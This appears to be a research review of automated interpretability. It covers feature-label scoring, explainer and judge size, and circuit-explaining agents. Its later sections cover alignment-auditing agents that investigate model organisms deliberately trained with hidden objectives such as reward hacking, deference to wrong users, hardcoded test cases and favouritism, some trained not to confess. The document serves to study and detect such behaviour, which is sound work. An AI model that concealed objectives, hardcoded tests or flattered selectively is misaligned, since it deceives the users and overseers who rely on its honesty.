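| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
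|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Says whether an excerpt activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compares vectors for label and excerpt | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the excerpt with and without the label | not reported | 0.34 |

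Scores for individual features are too unstable to justify two decimal places. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), changing the text corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer or the wording of the label. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. With simulation on one small model, the draw of excerpts alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation. The ten best-scoring features on one draw often overlapped no more than chance with the ten best on another. Detection was the most stable score overall. Rewording a label was enough to change its fuzzing score, even though fuzzing had agreed best with human raters. Averages over many features varied much less, so comparing explainers by their averages is safer than relying on the score of a single label.

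A label can also score highly when its feature responds to only some of the text the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but that did not respond at all to newly generated text meant to activate them. For three of the eight, the way the new text began may have been the cause.

### How much the explainer needs to know

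Paulo and colleagues also compared explainers of different sizes, along with labels that people wrote for 100 features. The table gives median scores.

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random labels) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

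The smallest explainer achieves most of the improvement over random labels, and the benefit of using a larger model seems to level off beyond 70 billion parameters. Perhaps most features need only common concepts that every language model has. Or the tests that need less compute may be so easy that better labels don't score higher, which would explain why labels written by people do no better than Llama 70B's on detection but clearly better on simulation. Claude might also have done better with a prompt written for it, since the researchers had tuned theirs for Llama.

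Transluce, an AI research lab, trained small models specifically for labelling. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than autoencoder features. They wrote two labels for each neuron because these neurons' activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

They first had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons. They scored the candidates with a simulator, a copy of Llama 8B fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task, and then trained GPT-4o-mini to write the winning labels directly. The tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the subject model, and they trained another copy of Llama 8B as an explainer on the best labels for 8,000 neurons. The explainer's labels scored higher than those from GPT-4o-mini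 with an ordinary prompt, and slightly higher than those from the tuned GPT-4o-mini.

The comparison with human labels used the tuned GPT-4o-mini, not the small Llama. On 100 neurons, its labels scored 0.61 on average, while those of the best of four human experts scored 0.55. Some of that gap probably comes from the number of attempts, because the model's label was the best of 25, while the expert tried about three per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the model's. With an ordinary Llama 70B as simulator, the model's labels scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

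An example from Choi and colleagues shows why generating many candidate labels helps. A neuron responded to fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and to the same letters in Cyrillic. The label that listed the fragments scored 0.86, while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08 because the neuron responded to spelling rather than meaning.

Transluce's result shows that a labeller can be small and cheap, but not that it needs little general knowledge. Every explainer in the experiment had knowledge of people, and the small one had learned from a vast amount of human writing before the researchers fine-tuned it. A model can learn what a good label looks like from the labels of 8,000 neurons, but it can hardly learn from them what reinforcement learning or an application deadline is. GPT-4o-mini would need an estimated 150 attempts without fine-tuning to match 50 from the tuned version,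 which suggests that it could already write the better labels and that fine-tuning helped it find them in fewer attempts.

The small Llama may also have had an advantage because it was labelling a model identical to the one it started as. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to label features of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions, without any excerpts. A judge rated how closely the models' labels matched existing ones from Neuronpedia, from 0 to 100. Llama 8B scored 76 on its own features. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 74 at best, and only 64 when the researchers did not first align its internal vectors with those of the smaller model. So the larger model's extra knowledge of the world did not help, at least in this set-up.

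Li and colleagues included a baseline that copies the label of the most similar feature in the training set, and it scored 58.5. Copying requires no knowledge of people, but the copied labels were written by language models that had a lot of that knowledge.

Larger explainers seem to do better in the results of *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). With models of 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, agreement with Neuronpedia's labels was about 20, 33 and 48 per cent in comparable early layers. However, each model labelled its own features, so the features differed as well as the explainer's size.

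### Labels for what a feature causes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a label should describe both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model do. One of their features is active on sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards the word "war". Together, these two observations suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars, which neither observation reveals alone.

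Their cheapest method takes a feature's direction v and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The subject model uses LayerNorm to rescale its final internal vector, then uses the matrix W_U to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The other method holds the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the list of tokens.

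To test the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the subject model continued prompts like "I think", and did the same for two random features. A judge then had to match the label to one of the three sets of text, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Labels based on outputs did better on this test than labels based on activating text, which were better at predicting which sentences would activate the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

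The two kinds of label often differed. When the researchers compared them by hand for 100 features, 41 pairs were similar and 13 had no clear relation. In another 23 pairs the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in the remaining 23 the labels described different parts of the feature's role, as in the war example.

Output evidence can also help to activate features that have no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its data had activated them, and activated 576 with prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. In 73 per cent of these cases, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough, and the mechanical search that found it required no understanding of what the tokens meant. Sentences that a language model had written for the purpose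 worked in 12 per cent, though the researchers tried about ten times as many token sequences as sentences.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that output labels may also hold up better as subject models become more capable. To describe what triggers a feature, an explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, which may be very complicated, while the feature's effect on the output can stay simple. They devised an *intervention score* for such labels:

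S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

Here z is the label, i is text that the subject model writes while the researchers amplify the feature, g is text it writes normally, and p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. The researchers compare features at equal strength, because amplifying any feature enough makes the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature made Gemma produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it.

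An interpreter that knew nothing about people could compute w and return the list of tokens, which might even be more useful than a bad label. But it takes knowledge of concepts to recognise that "trade", "bidding" and "culture" can all precede "war" in the same figurative sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that their method struggles with features that words do not naturally express, such as a token's position in the text.

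### The judge needs concepts too

An interpreter whose explainer had no knowledge of humans would still rely on the judge's knowledge of them. Like GPT-4 when it simulated neurons, the judge in the detection example needs a concept of regret, whoever wrote the label. Paulo and colleagues had judges of different sizes score the same labels. Shrinking the judge from 70 to 8 billion parameters lowered median detection scores from 0.74 to 0.70 and fuzzing scores from 0.76 to 0.70, the same drop as when they shrank the explainer. The judge's abilities evidently matter about as much as the explainer's, though size is only a rough guide to knowledge because small models are also worse at following instructions.

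The judge's knowledge also influences the labels. In Choi and colleagues' method, the simulator selects one of 25 candidate labels, and the next explainer learns from the selected labels. An explainer that proposed labels at random could eventually produce good ones this way, because the simulator would supply all the knowledge. Judging labels can also cost more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 to label 540 features with GPT-4.1 and $45 to score the labels.

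Some scores rely less on the judge. The encoder in embedding scoring is small, but it also learned from human text, and it agreed poorly with human raters. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes statistical tests among its seven scores. These tests compare activations on two sets of sentences without interpreting the sentences, but a language model must first write them and decide which ones the label covers. A program can replace the judge only when the label is purely mechanical, such as "active on 'wish' before 'had'".

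If labelling depends on knowledge of humans, an explainer model that is small or has little of this knowledge should do nearly as well as a large one on features for punctuation and code, but much worse on features for emotions and social situations. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing label scores across these types of feature.

A few papers come close to this comparison. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) has GPT-4o classify features as low-level, high-level or undiscernible and rate each from 1 to 5, but it uses the ratings to compare autoencoders. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o identify what kind of trigger each feature has, then averages the scores over 100 features. In *DECODE* (2026), interpretability researchers sort 16,384 Gemma features into five categories, but the categories describe how the labelling went, not what the features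 are about. GPT-4o's classifications would be enough for a first comparison if someone reported the scores separately for each class and repeated the test with a weaker explainer.

### How features get their labels now

Current practice is still close to the 2023 method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation and Delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, as the two dominant scoring systems. Anthropic labelled the features of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with an approach similar to OpenAI's. Many outside researchers get their labels from Neuronpedia. Its default labeller is Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and some features also have labels from Claude Sonnet.

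Newer methods mostly give the explainer better evidence. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not, to show what the label should exclude. *SAGE* (2025) has language models test and revise their labels over several rounds, much as GPT-4 did for OpenAI. All of these methods still use an ordinary language model to write the label.

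Better evidence may not help if nobody looks outside English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B on Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. He selected features whose labels described content rather than wording. Each feature also had to be active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, a good sign that it followed the meaning. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to an English paraphrase. That figure is an upper limit, because the selection favoured English and Russian. The features also missed the same Serbian sentences up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters, and the selection does not affect this comparison.

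The labels did not show this. An explainer that reads mostly English excerpts about violence will write "violent content", and a reader will assume that the label applies in any language. Karne points out that an auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" could miss the same deception in Serbian Cyrillic.

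## Agents that design their own interpretability experiments

In the labelling methods described so far, researchers decide in advance what evidence the language model will see. An interpretability agent can request more. It proposes an explanation, chooses an experiment that might refute it, and uses the result to revise the explanation. It therefore does much of a human researcher's work.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent that designs its own experiments on networks that process images. Its language model, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, writes short Python programs. These call tools to fetch the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images or edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test it on images of a bow tie worn by a pet and one worn by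 a child. For artificial neurons whose correct description was known, human judges preferred MAIA's labels to those of human experts 53 per cent of the time. But MAIA still needed people to catch confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

### An agent for explaining circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for circuits in language models. Search algorithms can now find the components of a circuit automatically. The researchers gave the agent the list of components in each circuit and asked it to explain what each one does.

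Most of the components are *attention heads*. At each token position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies information mainly from the positions with the largest weights. Head 9.9 is the one numbered 9 in layer 9.

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and has three main tools. The simplest reports a head's attention weights on a prompt. The *logit lens* shows which next token the model would predict if an internal vector were its final one. This is the calculation that Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied to a feature's direction, with the scores converted into probabilities. The third tool, *activation patching*, changes the model's computation instead of only observing it. While the subject model processes one prompt, a program replaces one component's output with the output it had on a different,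 counterfactual prompt. If the probability of the correct answer falls, the component was helping to produce that answer. Huang and colleagues' experiment with the years 2000 and 2023 used the same technique on groups of neurons.

The agent starts with 20 prompts, plus attention weights and logit-lens results for ten of them. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments, giving a reason for each. Its instructions require some patching. It used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

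Haklay and colleagues took six tasks from published papers in which human researchers had already explained the circuit.

| Task | Subject model | Circuit | Example prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | (same form) | Mary |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 blocks of neurons | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
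| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | The Chief Executive Officer -> CE | O |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | A list of coloured objects, then a question about the pencil's colour | blue |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | A list of boxes and their contents, then "Box F contains the" | apple |

### Head 9.9 and the drink

In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name. Head 9.9 is one of them. The mechanism relies on repetition and doesn't need to represent giving or receiving.

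The agent first found that, at the final "to", head 9.9 gave 0.81 of its attention to Joseph when Gregory was the giver and 0.87 to Ryan when Kenneth was the giver. The logit lens showed that the head's output strongly favoured the name it attended to. The agent proposed, among other things, that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whichever person is not acting, or attends to names early in the sentence. To separate these hypotheses, it wrote new prompts, including one that ended "Sarah talked to" and others that reversed the order of the names or introduced a third person. It also patched the head.

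In its final description, the agent called head 9.9 a specialised "human recipient identification" mechanism that operates in social situations and does not activate for companies or celestial bodies. It added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions tend to be reciprocal.

The agent correctly reported which name the head copies on these prompts, but much of the rest of its description is doubtful. In Wang and colleagues' account, other heads determine the choice of Mary over John, but the agent studied each head separately and credited head 9.9 with the whole decision. Head 9.9 is also very unlikely to be specialised for human recipients, because it belongs to the same model's acronym circuit, where its published role is to copy the "O" of "Officer". Haklay and colleagues list both roles but do not compare them with the agent's description.

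The failure on companies may come from the wording of the prompts. One test prompt ends "The company sent a proposal to", and the natural next word is "the", whereas a person's name can follow "to" directly. The agent also concluded from patching that the head stores position rather than identity, but this is hard to reconcile with the logit lens, which decodes the head's output as the recipient's name with a probability near 1.

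GPT-4 made a similar error when it extended its explanation of a colour neuron to magenta. Claude used the association between gifts and recipients to explain a head that mostly copies. An interpreter without the concept of a gift might have reported that the head copies the token it attends to. That explanation would have been less interesting, but it would also have covered the acronyms.

### Agreement with the human experts

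Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by having GPT-5 match each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. They also checked whether the agent had grouped the components as the experts had. The agent was competitive on both measures, though it usually fell short of a perfect match.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The counterfactual prompts used for patching in this system were chosen at random. The agent did not consistently outperform it. The researchers still consider the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses an important advantage, and point out that comparing final answers does not measure this ability.

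The comparison with expert groupings may also be too easy in places. The published account of the greater-than circuit has only two groups. All eight attention heads find the starting year, and all four blocks of neurons perform the greater-than comparison. Anyone who sorted the components by type would reproduce the expert grouping without running an experiment.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports larger benefits from iteration, for autoencoder features. Its agent revised a one-shot label up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven scores. A revision ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But a random ranking of one original and four revisions would put a revision first 80 per cent of the time. The true chance level is probably lower because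 the revisions resemble one another, but the percentages are still much weaker evidence than they look. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

When the circuit agent disagreed with the experts, the experts' description sometimes looked doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M had been published as a "previous token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 heads are supposed to fetch the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples and found that 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object less than half the time, one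 of them in only 2 per cent of cases. Some of these heads may still help in other ways, but the published description fits them badly. Both checks count where attention goes, which a program could do once somebody had specified the correct object.

### Findings that Claude had already read

The six circuits had already been published, so the answers might have been in Claude's training data. To test this, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the Mary and John circuit and one example sentence, then asked it about the circuit without giving it tools or web access.

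Claude named the 2022 paper and listed the circuit's heads by layer and number. It put 16 of the 18 heads in the correct groups, including all three name movers, but wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. A judge that knows the published answer may read it into a vague explanation.

Claude's knowledge of the published findings was hard to detect in the agent's work. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's vocabulary, though the one-shot system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the findings perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of them. A researcher who looked only for copied phrases or perfect answers would probably have missed the problem.

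A model can also answer without experiments, and without recalling the answer, by reasoning about what the task requires. When asked several times about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not recognise it, but described how such a circuit would have to work: bind each object to its box, store the pairing, find the box named in the question, and retrieve the object. This broadly agrees with the published account. Anyone who sees the prompt can work out most of these steps, because any mechanism that solves the task must do something like them. Claude's guesses about location were less accurate: it suggested that retrieval happens in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published retrieval heads are in layers 14 to 29.

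To find out whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They mixed each result r with a randomly shuffled copy of itself, r′, and gave the agent

(1 − α) · r + α · r′

When α was above 0.7, accuracy on the Mary and John task dropped substantially for both systems, so Claude was not just reciting from memory. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. That could be due to memory, or the pattern might still have been visible through the noise.

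A simple calculation suggests that it often was. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the recipient. At α = 0.7, the recipient keeps about 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26, while a random token receives 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61. The random token gets more attention on any single prompt, but it is a different token each time. The recipient gets about 0.26 on every prompt, so averaging over ten prompts would reveal the pattern.

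The drop at high noise is also consistent with Claude combining evidence and memory. The agent's instructions state which layer and head it is studying, and Claude might need a few real results to connect that head with what it has read. Renumbering the heads would have made the connection harder to draw, although the famous sentence about Mary and John would still have been a clue. The experiments clearly influenced the answers on this task, but we can't tell how much of the explanation Claude would have found without its research knowledge.

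### Circuits with no published explanation

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used circuits that no paper had explained component by component, to avoid testing a model on answers it might remember. They took 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, for tasks such as counting, sorting and computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Each network's program supplies the correct explanation for its 163 components. They left out two networks for the Mary and John task because a model might remember the answer.

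The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the component one of five role tags and describes the task of the whole circuit. The table gives the share of correct answers and the share of code that ran without errors.

| Language model | Role tag | Task | Task, without causal tests | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
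| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Always choosing the most common tag would be right 44 per cent of the time. The causal tests helped, though the agent could often identify the task without them. The three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They had more trouble designing a test that addressed the whole hypothesis and writing working code. A model trained only on science and mathematics could in principle have these engineering skills.

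An agent tested on new circuits can't recall the answer, but it can still guess it. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE with the same model, but performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. On four tasks, it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

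A test on a naturally trained model, Llama 3 8B, used a recently published circuit for adding three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the small networks, explained one correctly and got seven wrong. It often mistook components whose output resembled the answer for causes of the answer, an error that patching should have caught.

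### Swapping heads instead of comparing explanations

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate groupings of heads without relying on a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the subject model's output.

Each attention head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines where it attends and another (OV) that determines what it copies from there. For heads h₁ and h₂, a program exchanges the KQ weights, measures the change in the next-token probabilities, and then does the same separately with the OV weights. The distance between the heads is

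d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the divergence used in ablation scoring, here between the original probabilities and those after the swap. The program averages over 40 prompts.

The *silhouette score* then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, s is 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in each circuit.

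| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

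The experts' groups score well above random ones, which suggests that swapping detects something real. The agent's groups fall in between, but their scores vary so much between runs that its best acronym grouping outscores the experts'. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tend to agree better with the experts, so a researcher could use the score to choose among several runs when no expert answer exists. The rank correlation is 0.74 for the GPT-2 version of the Mary and John task but only 0.03 for the Pythia version.

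The score measures only how the heads are grouped, not how the groups are described. If Claude called the name movers "punctuation heads" but grouped them correctly, the score would not change. The experts' grouping for entity tracking scores 0.17, and it includes the 40 fetching heads, many of which do not behave as described. The method also does not prevent memorisation, because a recalled grouping scores as well as a discovered one. It covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

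The method's limits matter less for an interpreter without human knowledge, because swapping weights and comparing probabilities requires no concepts. A standard clustering program could form the groups from the distances, and a language model would only need to write the descriptions.

### Names, gifts and bookkeeping

Much of the circuit agent's work is routine, such as looking up token positions, requesting attention weights and comparing probabilities before and after patching. A program could do this, and could also detect that the token a head attends to is usually the token its output favours. That pattern describes most of a name mover head's behaviour.

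Designing new prompts relies more on knowledge of concepts. In one of the agent's test prompts, Mark writes a letter and James reads it, and the prompt ends when Mark hands it to someone. To write that, Claude had to know that letters have writers and readers and that people can hand them over. Replacing giving with talking, or people with companies, depends on knowing which changes might matter. None of this requires much knowledge of psychology, since the prompts don't depend on anyone's motives.

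But the one-shot system designed no prompts, and it matched the experts about as well as the agent did. Designing prompts, the part of the agent's work that draws most heavily on concepts, therefore produced no consistent gain on these tasks. This is limited evidence that the concepts are unnecessary, because the scoring did not reward explanations that hold up on new sentences and Claude still interpreted the results in the one-shot system.

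Experience may also be able to replace research knowledge. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) explains autoencoder features and turns its successful revisions into reusable skills that guide its later choices of tools and experiments. An interpreter not trained on research papers could build up experience in this way, though this agent still uses an ordinary language model to do so.

All six of Haklay and colleagues' tasks have a rigid format. A program with a list of names could turn one sentence about a gift between Mary and John into thousands of counterfactual prompts without representing what a gift is. A template for flattery would be much harder to write, because whether a compliment is flattery depends on what the speaker believes and wants.

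## Agents that audit models for hidden objectives

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has objectives or habits that its developers do not want, such as flattering its users or favouring one country's interests. Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has any, so an audit that finds none may have missed them. Researchers therefore test their methods on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a concealed objective or behaviour. In an *auditing game*, investigators who do not know what the concealed objective or behaviour is have to find it.

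Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the format in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human ratings. The reward model makes systematic errors, and a language model that hacks the reward gives the answers that the reward model overrates, even if people do not want them. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

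Some techniques from this game rely on a chat model's ability to write more than the assistant's replies. An investigator can have it write the user's next message or continue raw text with no chat format. This text may contain information that the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

It is hard to compare such techniques using human teams, because people cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and few experts are available. Anthropic therefore built language-model agents to do the auditing.

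### Three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three agents with different jobs. The investigator, which works most like the human teams, talks to the subject model, searches that model's training data and uses interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by talking to the model.

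The investigator solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of its attempts, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. If attempts were independent, four would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). The outer agent had many attempts to draw on, so recognising the right finding seems to have been harder than producing it.

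The evaluation agent starts from a description of a behaviour and builds a test that measures how often a model shows it. Its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, both agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research work, and with behaviours that are hard to provoke. The red-teaming agent also produces many transcripts that a person has to read.

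Anthropic reports that the investigator sometimes lost track of a long investigation in a way that a human would not. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the success rates may overstate how well the investigator would do on other models.

The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning the game, and neither depends much on psychology. An auditor needs concept knowledge to notice an excess of bottled water and research knowledge to suspect a faulty reward model as the cause.

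### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A single game cannot show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version defers to users who are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gets peppier as a conversation goes on. They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents about it. In each pair, one model was trained harder than the other not to confess.

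The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the subject model, and in most configurations it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten predictions, and another language model checks whether any of them match the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The criterion is lenient, since an agent can meet it with nine of its ten predictions wrong. An agent that listed ten common faults of AI systems without investigating would presumably meet it sometimes. Some of the behaviours, such as hardcoding test cases (writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests), had also appeared in Anthropic's 2025 tests, so later auditors may have read about them.

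| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, sampling user messages, or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starts of answers, with inputs from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with inputs from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Raw text, with inputs from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
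| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auxiliary model, a second copy of Haiku, made the most difference. It writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, so the investigator no longer has to write them. Anthropic's *Petri* is an open-source auditing agent that turns short instructions into test conversations. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to shift its answers, in this case away from dishonest ones.

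Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training not to confess. The five tools averaged a 46.9 per cent success rate on these models, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

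### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and had a language model decide whether the output pointed to the true behaviour. Several tools did well on this test but failed to help the agent.

The agent often neglected the tool it was given, and it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it from testing the subject model. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, the agent ran about a third as many tests as in runs with chat alone, and in half of them it used those tests to pursue ideas taken from Petri. As a result, it found deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone) but concern for animal welfare less often (37 against 60). Steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults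 they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent also misread good evidence. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. For the peppy model, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Counting the exclamation marks in each turn might have worked better. The circuit agent made a similar mistake with head 9.9, choosing a social explanation over a simpler one.

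### One successful investigation

A model with Contextual Optimism, one of the 14 behaviours, gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. With chat alone the agent rarely found this behaviour, and none of the activation tools helped. When the agent could use the auxiliary model to sample user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both models had the weaker training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how the agent succeeded, and the right-hand column of the table gives the knowledge that each step appears to need.

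| Step | What happens | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auxiliary model writes varied openings for conversations | Concepts, such as what people use an assistant for |
| 2 | The subject model writes the user messages that might follow | None on the agent's part |
| 3 | The agent notices that invented users claim to work at Anthropic | Concepts, though a word count might be enough |
| 4 | It suspects that the model treats people differently according to their employer | **Psychological:** favouritism as a possible motive |
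| 5 | It approaches the model as users from different AI companies | **Psychological:** a scenario that gives the model someone to favour |
| 6 | It compares the replies, which are effusive only for Anthropic researchers | Concepts, such as praise and enthusiasm |
| 7 | It concludes that the model favours these researchers | **Psychological** if it attributes a motive, otherwise only a difference in tone |

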